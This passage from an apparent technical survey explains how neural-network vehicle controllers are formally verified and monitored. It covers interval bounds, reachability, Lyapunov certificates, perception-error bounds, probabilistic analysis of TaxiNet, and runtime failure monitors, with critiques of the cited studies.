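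A loose bound never proves a false claim, but it can leave true ones unproved. The interval proves that the output stays below 1. The output also stays below 0.6, but the interval is too loose to prove this, so checking that requirement returns "unknown".

Splitting the input range tightens the bound. Interval arithmetic gives [0.3, 0.7] for each half of the range and [0.4, 0.6] when the range is split into quarters. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Splitting every input into four gives 16 pieces for two inputs and about 4 trillion for 21. Everett describes limiting this growth by sampling some outputs first, then splitting no further any piece whose bounds already lie within the range of those samples.

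The CROWN method tracks how each neuron depends on the input by bounding it above and below with straight lines. In the example, the lines are exactly e + 1 and e + 0.5, so e cancels and the bound is 0.5. If e can range from −1 to 1, the second neuron switches off when e is below −0.5, and no single line fits it. CROWN then uses e + 0.5 as the lower line and 0.75(e + 1) as the upper one, which puts the output in [0, 0.5]. This is the true range here, while interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 2]. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer, so the result is rarely exact.

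To verify a ReLU network exactly, a tool must treat each neuron that might switch between active and inactive as two cases. Fifty such neurons give up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. Leading tools therefore compute bounds first and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

### Closing the loop

Bounds on the steering command don't show where the car goes. To find the reachable set, a tool alternates between the network and the vehicle:

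1. Start with a set of possible lateral errors and headings.
2. Bound the steering commands that the network can give for that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound every state the vehicle can get into during the next control cycle.
4. Check that all of these states are inside the lane, then repeat from the states at the end of the cycle.

The hand-written rule from the bicycle-model example, δ = −0.5y − 0.3θ (y in metres, angles in degrees), shows how the over-approximation grows. Suppose the car travels at 25 m/s, receives ten commands a second, and starts parallel to the lane and up to 0.2 m off centre. In the model it returns smoothly to the centre. But if the calculation keeps separate intervals for y, θ and δ, it loses the connection between the error and its correction. It then has to allow for a car on the left that steers further left:

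| Time | True largest lateral error | Bound from separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.5 s | below 0.20 m | 0.25 m |
| 1.0 s | below 0.20 m | 0.64 m |
| 1.2 s | below 0.20 m | 1.07 m |

After 1.2 seconds the bound exceeds the 0.9 m margin and the proof fails, although the controller is safe.

The remedy is to keep the command as a formula. The next heading is then 0.72θ − 0.46y, the correction still depends on the error, and the set shrinks by about 14% per cycle in the long run. A Taylor model does this for curved motion by writing the state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval that covers the polynomial's approximation error. A star set describes the states as a centre plus weighted combinations of fixed directions, with linear limits on the weights. It passes through a layer's weighted sums exactly, and a ReLU whose input could be positive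 or negative splits it into two stars. Splitting the starting set also helps, because curves are closer to straight lines over a short range.

A formula that approximates a real network always has some error. If it can differ from the network's command by up to 0.05 degrees, the calculation has to allow for a constant steering error of that size. The bound on lateral error then can't settle below 0.1 m, the distance at which the rule's correction cancels the steering error.

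ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that more frequent control updates usually improve driving but shrink the region that tools can prove safe, because each extra step adds error. In the example, the bound computed with separate intervals eventually grows by 34% every tenth of a second at ten commands a second, and by 38% at DAVE-2's rate of 30 commands a second.

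### A proof for a racing car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified networks this way and then ran them on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car that drove along hallways at up to 2.4 m/s. Ten times a second, the network used a lidar scan, a set of distances that a laser measures in different directions, to choose a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but these networks used only 21, 41 or 61. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and learned in simulation with one of two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG or TD3.

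The researchers wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide would drive for seven seconds through one right-angle turn without coming within 0.3 m of a wall. They used Verisig, a tool that rewrites the network as equations of the same kind as those for the car's motion. A second program, Flow*, then uses Taylor models to bound the solutions of both sets of equations. The researchers divided the strip into 0.5 cm slices, and where the proof failed, they tried 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm slices.

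| Lidar rays | Networks tried | Networks proved safe | Average time per slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 12 | 7 | 1.0 to 2.4 hours |
| 41 | 2 | 1, except for 2 of its 100 slices | 3.3 hours |
| 61 | 2 | 0 | no result |

One of the quicker proofs took 53 hours of processor time (40 slices at 79 minutes each), though an 80-core machine could work on many slices at once. The network accounted for only about a tenth of that time. The lidar model took most of it, because when the car's position is uncertain, a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both possibilities. The proof also can't be reused unchanged for the next turn, because the car is moving faster at the end of the seven seconds than at the start.

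Ivanov and colleagues then drove the physical car ten times with each of the twelve 21-ray networks, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They did this once with most reflective surfaces covered and once with them exposed. Grouping their results by whether the proof had succeeded gives these numbers of runs without a collision:

| Networks | Surfaces covered | Surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
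| 7 proved safe | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not proved safe | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

When the surfaces were covered, networks without a proof did about as well as those with one (90% against 91%), although Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe driving in that setting. With the surfaces exposed, the training algorithm mattered more than the proof. TD3 networks completed 54 of 60 runs and DDPG networks 22 of 60. The two DDPG networks with a proof completed only 2 of 20 runs between them, while two without one completed 8 of 10 each.

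The crashes happened because the lidar model used in the proof assumed that every ray measured the true distance. A laser ray that bounces off a shiny surface may not return, so the scan shows open space where there is a wall. Removing five rays near the corner in simulation caused similar crashes, and the researchers could not train a network that coped with the missing rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) returns to the same car and treats the missing rays as adversarial noise.

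### Certificates for unlimited time

Seven seconds is a short drive. To cover unlimited time, engineers can look for a function of the vehicle's state that limits where the vehicle can ever go. For small angles and continuous correction, the hand-written rule at 25 m/s gives

dy/dt = 0.436θ and dθ/dt = −4.63y − 2.78θ.

Now let V = y² + 0.094θ². In the rate of change of V, the terms that contain both y and θ cancel, which leaves

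dV/dt = −0.52θ².

This is never positive, so V can't increase. A car that starts 0.2 m off centre and pointing 2 degrees off has V ≈ 0.42. Since y² can't exceed V, the car never strays more than 0.65 m from the centre.

V works here as a barrier certificate, a function with a level that the system can't cross and that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. Every state with a lateral error of 0.9 m or more has V of at least 0.81, so a car that starts below that level stays in its lane. A Lyapunov function meets a stronger condition: it keeps falling until the system reaches its target. It therefore also shows that the car returns to the lane centre. (Barrier functions can also serve as live filters that correct unsafe commands.)

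Finding a suitable function is the hard part. If a network's command can differ from the rule by 0.05 degrees, V can rise slightly when the car is almost parallel to the lane, and the proof using V fails. The function y² + 0.1yθ + 0.064θ² still works as a barrier. Failing to find such a function doesn't show whether the controller is safe.

Reachability analysis needs no such guess, and it shows where the vehicle can be at each moment. It covers unlimited time only if the set of reachable states eventually fits back inside an earlier one. With a certificate, a tool has to check only one control step for every state in a region, so errors don't build up over time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test problem in which tools must verify a Lyapunov function for a neural controller of a simplified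 drone. The problem's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network, which makes the check easier. The resulting proof applies to the real drone only as far as that network matches its motion.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use a method that can also prove safety over unlimited time. It divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and computes which cells the vehicle can move to from each one. Beginning with the starting cells, it traces these moves until it finds no new cells. If none of the cells it reaches is unsafe, the vehicle stays safe indefinitely. The method doesn't require guessing a function, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

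### A lane-keeping network with a Lyapunov proof

Quan, Kim and Chung (2023), in *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification*, used a Lyapunov function for a network that steers a simulated car. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries some numbers from each step to the next as memory. It reads the car's heading error and its distance from the lane centre at a point ahead. They trained it to imitate a controller that plans ahead using the car's future speed, which is available in recorded drives but not to a car on the road.

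They checked the proof after training:

1. Replace each neuron's curve, tanh(p), with the region between two straight lines. The curve always lies between 0 and p, so a proof that holds for every curve in that region also holds for tanh.
2. Let the speed vary within set limits.
3. Put the car's state and the network's memory into one list of numbers, ζ, and search for a matrix P that makes V = ζᵀPζ fall by at least 19% per step, for every permitted curve and speed.
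4. Add bends and a limited disturbance. V may then stop falling, but it stays below a bound σ that follows

σ(next) = 0.81 × σ(now) + d² + φ²

Here d is the largest disturbance and φ measures the effect of the road's curvature. Because V is at least a fixed multiple of the squared lateral error, σ also limits the lateral error. The limit depends on the road, so the car has to update it while driving.

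Quan and colleagues trained the network for speeds of 70 to 100 km/h on data from Korean highways. On a simulated test road with new speeds and bends, the lateral error stayed within the computed limit. They did not test the controller on a physical car. The vehicle model omits tyre slip, and the proof assumes that the measured lane position is correct, much as the racing-car proof assumed that the lidar readings were.

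The conditions printed in the paper also need correcting. They require a certain matrix to have no positive part, but their restriction on two of its components makes this impossible. The first condition also has no term to offset the road's curvature, and the errors can't be expected to shrink to zero on a bend. Lifting the restriction and relying on the second condition, which allows for disturbances, gives a valid argument. These are probably mistakes in the write-up, but readers can't confirm the reported proof from the printed conditions alone.

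### What current tools can prove

Two yearly competitions track the tools. ARCH-COMP has a category for closed-loop systems with neural controllers. In Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools attempted 12 problems. None of the problems is lane keeping. The closest are a cruise controller, a simple car model that must drive to a target, and a robot that must avoid an obstacle. Three of the tools needed these times, in seconds:

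| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, lead car brakes | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Car drives to a target | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Robot avoids obstacle, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Robot avoids obstacle, trained on sets of states | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Drone with 12 state variables | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |

The car problem covers ten seconds of driving, but the starting area is only 5 cm across if the positions are in metres. The two robot rows show how much training affects verification. Both networks have the same size and task, but one was trained on single states and the other on whole sets of nearby states. CORA verified the set-trained network about 180 times faster. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the network trained on single states, but only 25 for the set-trained one.

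No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. Long runs with frequent control steps remain difficult. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, which has 500 control steps in ten seconds, CORA succeeded only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width. At DAVE-2's rate, ten seconds of driving would take 300 control steps.

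A proof can also depend on the controller's timing. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models controllers as acting continuously, and under that assumption it found a run that violates the requirement. A proof for a steering network therefore has to use the car's actual control timing, including any delay.

Tools that check a network on its own can attempt much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 3,618 problems, with networks of up to 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN, which builds on CROWN, came first, followed by vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

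Verification tools can contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. It also includes 60 problems with violations that are deliberately hard to find, so any tool that reports a proof for one of them is probably faulty. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance when checking violations, and Ladner and colleagues note that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a reported violation overturns another tool's proof only if the violation holds without any tolerance.

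## Proving safety when the controller sees through a camera

The proofs in the previous section start from numbers, such as lateral error or lidar distances, that can be calculated from the vehicle's position with a known formula. No exact formula gives the image a camera will record from a given position, because the image also depends on the light, the weather, the road surface and everything else in view. Unless engineers specify which images are possible, a tool can't work out which steering commands are possible, so its calculation of where the car can go stops at the first control cycle.

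Researchers replace the camera with something they can analyze mathematically: a limit on the perception error, a model that generates the images, or a measured rate at which the network misreads the scene. The proof holds for that replacement and applies to the road only as far as real images match it.

### What a proof about pixels leaves out

Much of the work on verifying image networks proves a simpler property, that the steering command stays within a narrow range when the brightness of each pixel in one recorded image varies slightly. A network that always commanded "straight ahead" would pass this check on every image, because its output doesn't depend on the pixels, but it would steer the car off the road at the first bend.

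Limits on how much each pixel can change also describe camera movement poorly. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a slight change in camera angle can change every pixel. If a white lane line moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along one edge go from dark to white. A limit wide enough to allow that change at every pixel would allow any image.

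Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, vary features of the image instead of pixels. Their method, SEVIN, uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them:

1. Record images and steering commands from a car driving round a track in CARLA, and shrink the images to 80 × 64 pixels. Train the autoencoder to compress each image into eight numbers.
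2. Group the compressed images by steering range, and enclose each group in a flat-sided region of the eight-dimensional space.
3. Connect the rebuilding half of the autoencoder to the steering network, so that eight numbers go in and a steering command comes out.
4. Use the verification tool α,β-CROWN to prove that every point in a region gives a command in the matching range.

They checked five such properties on two steering networks. They then repeated the proofs with brightness changes and motion blur, which DeepTest could only sample one image at a time. These are the numbers of properties they proved:

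| Images | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 80% to 120% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 60% to 140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 50% to 150% | not run | 3 of 5 |
| Blur over 1 or 2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 3 or 4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 5 or 6 pixels | not run | 5 of 5 |

All but one of the proofs took less than a second. Checking the same kind of property over all 5,120 pixels took 7 to 11 times as long.

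These results don't show that the car stays in its lane. One of the properties allows any command between −0.1 and 0.1, which includes a constant pull to one side, and the calculation doesn't model the car's motion. The grouping in step 2 is another weakness, because it is formally defined by the network's own steering command. If the network steers right on a left-hand bend, the image goes into the right-turn group, and the mistake counts as correct behaviour in the proof.

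The proof also covers only images that the autoencoder can rebuild. If the eight numbers can't represent a fallen branch, no rebuilt image contains one, and the proof doesn't cover how the network would react to one.

### Bounding the perception error

The problem is easier for a system with a lane detector and a separate controller, because only a few numbers pass between them. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, replaced the detector with a limit on how wrong those numbers may be. Their example is a simulated electric car with LaneNet, a network that finds the lane lines in a 512 × 256 image. Further software converts the lines into two readings, the distance d from the lane centre and the heading difference ψ. The Stanley controller, a standard steering rule, then computes

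δ = ψ + arctan(K d / v)

and caps the result at the steering limit. Here v is the speed and K sets how strongly the car corrects its position. With K = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, a car that is parallel to the lane and 0.5 m off centre steers back at 2.9 degrees.

The car counts as safe if the centre of its front axle stays within 2.0 m of the lane centre on a straight road. It may start up to 1.2 m off centre and up to 15 degrees off the lane's direction. To prove safety, Hsieh and colleagues require that a tracking error never grows from one step to the next. They tried three definitions of this error, the simplest being the distance from the lane centre.

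Suppose the car is 0.5 m off centre and pointing 2 degrees outwards. With correct readings, the controller turns the wheels 4.9 degrees inwards, so they point 2.9 degrees inwards relative to the lane. The car moves further from the centre only if the wheels point outwards, so it can tolerate reading errors that reduce the inward steering by up to 2.9 degrees. At 0.1 m off centre the allowance is only 0.6 degrees, and at the exact centre it is zero.

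Hsieh and colleagues build the region of allowed readings like this:

1. Divide the starting states into 40, 80 or 160 cells. In the grid of 80, each cell covers 0.3 m of position and 3 degrees of heading.
2. For each cell, run LaneNet on at least 300 simulated images with known true positions. Fit a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's typical reading from the true values, which accounts for any constant bias.
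3. Use an optimiser to find the nearest reading to the predicted one that would make the tracking error grow. Draw a disc around the predicted reading that stops just short of it.
4. Replace LaneNet with "any reading in the disc", and use CBMC, a verification tool for C programs, to check the controller's code together with the car's equations of motion.

The proof shows that the controller prevents the tracking error from growing if LaneNet's readings stay inside the disc. It does not show that the readings will stay inside. The evidence for that is a count of how many readings on new images fall inside the disc.

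In the finest grid, this share exceeded 90% in several cells. It was highest when the test images showed only two-lane roads. It was low wherever the tracking error was close to zero, because the disc shrinks to almost nothing there. Hsieh and colleagues consider the low share unimportant at the lane centre, where the car is already in the right place.

But their main definition of tracking error, |ψ + arctan(K d / v)|, is also zero when the car is well off centre and pointing back at a matching angle. The cells with low shares therefore form a band across the whole grid. Limiting this error also doesn't by itself keep the car in its lane, because the error can be zero 3 m from the centre. Using the plain distance from the centre as the error avoids this problem.

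Even a share of 90% is not enough, because the proof requires every reading to be inside the disc. If successive readings were independent, the chance of ten in a row falling inside would be only 35%. However, some readings outside the disc are harmless, because the disc treats an error of one metre as equal to an error of one radian, or 57 degrees. In the example above, its radius would be about 0.05, which allows a heading error of 2.9 degrees but a position error of only 5 cm, although the controller could tolerate 50 cm. An ellipse stretched along the position axis would include more of the harmless readings.

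All the images showed straight roads by day or at dawn. On a wet road at night, more readings might fall outside the disc. The safety argument would then fail, even though the proof about the controller would still be valid. Engineers who knew the car's true position could measure the new share of readings outside the disc without repeating the proof. Hsieh and colleagues saw the same pattern with a simulated farm robot that steers between crop rows with 0.23 m to spare on each side.

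### Drawing the images from geometry

An end-to-end network has no separate lane estimate to bound, so proving it safe requires a model that produces whole images. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) builds such a model from camera geometry for a network that lands a plane. The model draws only the runway's two edge lines, in black and white, at 16 × 16 pixels.

Projecting a three-dimensional scene onto an image involves division, which a ReLU network can't reproduce exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid this by describing the plane's position in terms of where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image. A pixel is then lit if a line crosses one of its four sides. Testing for a crossing takes only sums and absolute values, and ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly:

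|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A network with fixed weights represents the camera, using 68 neurons per pixel for each line. Connecting it to the landing network produces a single network that takes the plane's position as input and that ordinary verification tools can verify.

They divided the possible positions into 4,096 regions and calculated how much the command could vary within a region before the plane might enter a specified unsafe state. This calculation covered the next 20 steps, or two seconds of flight. They then checked that the network stayed within that limit, which took 76 seconds per region on average. At that rate, all 4,096 regions would take about 86 hours. They report times for 100 random regions and for the first 500, and conclude that the network is safe.

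The camera network grows with image size, and at 360 × 200 pixels it would need 4.9 million neurons for each line. The model also leaves out noise, shadows and tyre marks, so the proof doesn't apply to real images that contain any of these, and the plane can't detect when this happens.

Estornell and colleagues divide the scene into parts, such as a cart and the pole balanced on it, and specify how each part shifts or rotates as the system moves. A tool then calculates upper and lower limits for every pixel of each part and layers the parts into one image. The limits depend on the system's state, so they exclude most of the images that fixed pixel limits would allow.

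The method handles colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the images for one time step took 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 for the cart and pole, and 26 for a two-link arm. The resulting reachable sets were useful for several steps ahead, but looser for larger images.

None of these systems is a vehicle, and the camera never moves. When a car moves sideways, nearby parts of the road shift further across the image than distant ones, so a steering network would also need limits for changes of perspective. The scene must also consist of known objects. If the engineer's list of objects doesn't include pedestrians, the calculated images won't either, and the proof doesn't cover a road with a pedestrian on it.

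### Learning to draw the images

A generative network can learn what a real scene looks like from recorded images. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe a system that Sydney Katz and colleagues built for a plane taxiing on a runway. Its generator takes the plane's distance p from the centre line, its heading error θ, and two extra numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent other variation in the scene. It outputs the image that a camera on the wing might record. A second network estimates p and θ from this image, and a simple rule steers the plane:

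φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Joining the image generator to the controller produces a seven-layer network with four inputs, so the methods for controllers that take the vehicle's state as input also apply to it. To make the proof manageable, Katz and colleagues reduced the images from 200 × 360 in colour to 8 × 16 in grey and replaced their original generator with a simpler one. The proof therefore covers only a controller that takes 128 pixels as input. It also assumes that the controller issues one command per second, during which the plane travels 5 m.

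The two extra numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which values correspond to a particular morning's light. The tool has to allow their full range at every step, which makes the bounds very loose. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues removed these numbers by training a world model that draws exactly one 96 × 96 image for each state. During training, they gave extra weight to the pixels that most affect the controller's command, and penalised generated images that led to a different command from the real ones.

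Their only driving test concerns braking, not steering. A car in CARLA approaches a stationary one from 6 to 8 m away at 6 to 6.4 m/s. Over two seconds it must not hit the other car, and it must finish no more than 3.5 m from it. Geng and colleagues compared their model with a generator that has two extra numbers:

| Measurement | With extra numbers | One image per state |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the brake command (0 to 1) | 0.123 | 0.025 |
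| Average deviation from driving on real images | 5.3% of the range | 4.5% of the range |
| Average width of the bounds on the safety margin | 1.83 m | 0.48 m |
| Time per starting set | 1.2 s | 0.7 s |

Even with one image per state, the images and the controller caused about 78% of the remaining looseness on this task, and the car's equations of motion caused the rest. Geng and colleagues reduced this looseness by cutting the starting set into smaller pieces, choosing each cut by simulating both halves and comparing the controller's commands. For 44% of the starting set, the tool determined within 800 seconds whether the requirement held, compared with 13% when it halved every dimension each time.

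A proof with this model gives tighter bounds but covers less variation than a proof with the extra numbers, because allowing only one image per state means assuming one kind of light and one road surface. The model also depends on the controller. When Geng and colleagues gave the command penalty a very large weight, the image error nearly tripled, yet the simulated drives stayed closer to the real ones. A model trained this way reproduces what one particular controller responds to, and may be wrong for a retrained one.

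Geng and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the simulated loop. To apply them to a real car, engineers would need a limit on how far the real drive can deviate from the simulated one, and an average deviation of 4.5% doesn't provide one. The model may also fail with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

### Calculating the chance of failure

A worst-case proof has to allow for every misreading that could occur, however rare. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, instead calculate how likely the misreadings are to cause a failure. They studied TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed to keep planes on the centre line of a taxiway, using the full 360 × 200 images. They divided the plane's position into five bands and its heading into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions.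 These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet placed the plane in the correct position band for only 62% of the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined the network's accuracy rates with a simple controller and a simple model of the plane's motion to form a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The tool PRISM then calculates the chance that the plane leaves the taxiway, by straying more than 8 m from the centre line, or turns more than 35 degrees from that line.

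The published model is small enough to follow by hand. The plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The most likely way off the taxiway takes three moves:

1. A misreading makes the plane turn right when it should go straight. The probability is 0.27.
2. The plane is now right of centre and pointing right. It continues in that direction instead of turning back, with probability 0.20, and enters the outermost band.
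3. It makes the same mistake again, with probability 0.17, and leaves the taxiway.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 0.009. The other three-move routes add almost nothing, so the plane has about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves. A worst-case analysis of the same table would show only that the plane can leave.

PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to analyse 29 moves. But the misreading rates are estimates from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the chance of failure. This was much slower, and they couldn't get beyond three moves in two hours. The intervals also leave out any misreading that never occurred in the data. For instance, TaxiNet never placed the plane left of centre in the 629 images from the far right band. With that many images, the true rate could be almost 0.5% (at 95% confidence),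 and this misreading can steer the plane straight off the taxiway.

The model also treats misreadings at different steps as independent, but glare that hides the centre line in one image will probably hide it in the next. If one patch of glare caused all three mistakes, the chance of leaving would be close to the chance of meeting the glare, not the product of three separate probabilities.

The same assumption affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added. It checks the activity of TaxiNet's neurons for patterns associated with large errors, rejects about 18% of images, and takes a new image each time. In the model, this lowers the chance of leaving within three moves from 0.9% to about 0.4%. But that calculation is based on the assumptions that a new image is as likely to pass as any other and that the plane doesn't move while the safeguard takes one.

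The calculation is valid only if the test images fairly represent what the plane will encounter. If it rains, or the airport repaints the centre line, the misreading rates change and the 0.9% no longer applies. Engineers can rerun the calculation in a fraction of a second, but first they need enough images from the new conditions, each labelled with the plane's true position.

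## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Cars on the road encounter conditions that their tests and proofs did not cover. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor to detect problems and a fallback controller to respond to its warnings. In the bicycle-model example, the monitor and fallback have about two seconds in total to detect a problem and respond.

### Unfamiliar images

SelfOracle, one of the methods that Naziri and Stocco compared with Foresee, looks for camera images unlike those from normal driving. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe how it works:

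1. Train an autoencoder to compress and rebuild images from normal driving.
2. Calculate the reconstruction error, which is the mean squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. If the autoencoder has seen only sunshine, it usually rebuilds a snowy road badly and the error is large.
3. Fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving.
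4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and set the threshold at the error that normal images exceed with probability ε.
5. While the car drives, average the last few errors, so that one odd image doesn't cause an alarm. Warn if the average exceeds the threshold.

For DAVE-2's images, the fitted curve had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 15/392 ≈ 0.038. The threshold is 0.056 for ε = 5% and 0.065 for ε = 1%.

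Stocco and Calzana tested the monitor on recordings of DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur driving three simulated tracks. All three networks had learned to drive in sunshine, and most of the test drives added darkness, rain, snow or fog. A warning counted as correct if it came within a three-second window that ended about four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. These are the results for the variant that predicted the most failures:

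| Accepted rate ε | Failures predicted | False alarms in sunshine | False alarms in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% of windows | 11.9% of windows |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% of windows | 5.2% of windows |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the detailed results show 4.6%.

A poorly set threshold can make a good detector miss most failures. Another variant, which predicted each image from the ones before it, ranked dangerous windows above safe ones almost as reliably, but at ε = 5% it predicted only 10% of the failures because its threshold was too high.

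SelfOracle also does not monitor the steering network. If a badly trained network misses a bend in sunshine, the images look normal until the car is leaving the road.

### Attention maps

An attention map shows which pixels most affect the steering command. *ADS Testing with Attention* (Prazeres, 2023) describes ThirdEye, a monitor that calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would change the command. It averages the result over 20 noisy copies of the image to reduce random fluctuations. In normal driving, the most influential pixels lie along the edges of the lane. A few seconds before the car leaves the road, many of them may lie in the background.

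ThirdEye reduces each attention map to a single score and sets its threshold as SelfOracle does. One of its two best scores is meant to measure the change from one map to the next. As printed, the formula sums the differences without taking absolute values, so it measures only the change in the map's average brightness. If attention moved from the lane lines to the verge at equal strength, the score would be zero.

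*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a second network trained to predict PilotNet's steering errors. The second network predicted these errors better from saliency maps than from the camera images.

Prazeres reports that ThirdEye predicted every failure of a set of mutated DAVE-2 networks, 35% more than SelfOracle did.

### Disagreement between networks

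A monitor can also estimate how uncertain a steering network is. *Mind the Gap!* used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off. Another method is to train an ensemble of several copies of the network, each starting from different random weights. With either method, widely varying steering angles indicate high uncertainty.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared both methods with SelfOracle and ThirdEye. They used recorded drives by DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator, with 265 failures in three benchmarks:

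- **Extreme conditions:** 21 laps with darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination.
- **Moderate conditions:** 30 laps with rain, snow or fog at ten strengths, in normal light.
- **Mutants:** laps in sunshine by faulty networks made with DeepCrime.

They checked for a warning one, two and three seconds before the car left the road. These are averages over the three benchmarks:

| Monitor | Detected 1 s before | Detected 2 s before | Detected 3 s before | Share of alarms that were correct |
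|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

SelfOracle did worst on the mutants, where it detected 57% of failures on average, compared with 92% for the ensemble of five and 95% for ThirdEye. But SelfOracle scored 75 and ThirdEye 66 on the study's overall measure, which weights missed failures more heavily than false alarms. This is the reverse of Prazeres's ranking. Grewal and colleagues changed the time windows to match each recording's frame rate and chose the best threshold for each monitor.

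In extreme conditions, the ensemble of 50 detected most failures without any false alarms, but 58% of the smaller ensemble's alarms were false. The paper's abstract describes the first result as true of ensembles in general. The smaller ensemble is more practical because it takes 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 17.7 for the larger one. ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as an ensemble.

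The false-alarm figures are probably optimistic. Grewal and colleagues picked the thresholds after seeing the results and seem to have counted false alarms on the same three sunny laps they used to fit the thresholds.

Newly trained, healthy copies of DAVE-2 scored the recordings, so on the mutant laps the scores measured how unusual the view had become, not the uncertainty of the faulty network that was steering. As in differential testing, the networks can also give the same wrong answer. Because the monitors only scored recordings, the study doesn't show that a three-second warning would have prevented a failure. It cites earlier work for the claim that three seconds is enough at 30 mph (48 km/h).

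### Newer monitors

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, question whether a monitor needs access to a network's internal activity. They tested this on LaneSegNet, which maps lanes, and VAD, which plans a path. They measured the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad frame as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 0.5.

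For LaneSegNet, a frame counted as bad if the lanes the network found were off by more than half a metre on average. A monitor that used the network's internal activity scored 0.78, and one that used only its output scored 0.83. For VAD, a monitor that used internal activity scored 0.87, and one that used the planned path, the driving command and the car's own motion scored 0.92. Adding internal activity to the simpler monitors did not clearly improve them.

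Even after the better LaneSegNet monitor rejected the 40% of frames it rated riskiest, 23% of the remaining frames had lane errors above half a metre.

Other researchers have used monitors to trigger braking. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, RiskMonitor, to predict whether a planned path will cause a collision. In simulated dangerous scenarios, braking to a standstill when RiskMonitor raised an alarm cut the collision rate of the driving system UniAD from 63.9% to 23.7%. This is stronger evidence than a detection rate on recordings because it shows the effect of braking on what happened next, but the test measured collisions, not lane keeping.

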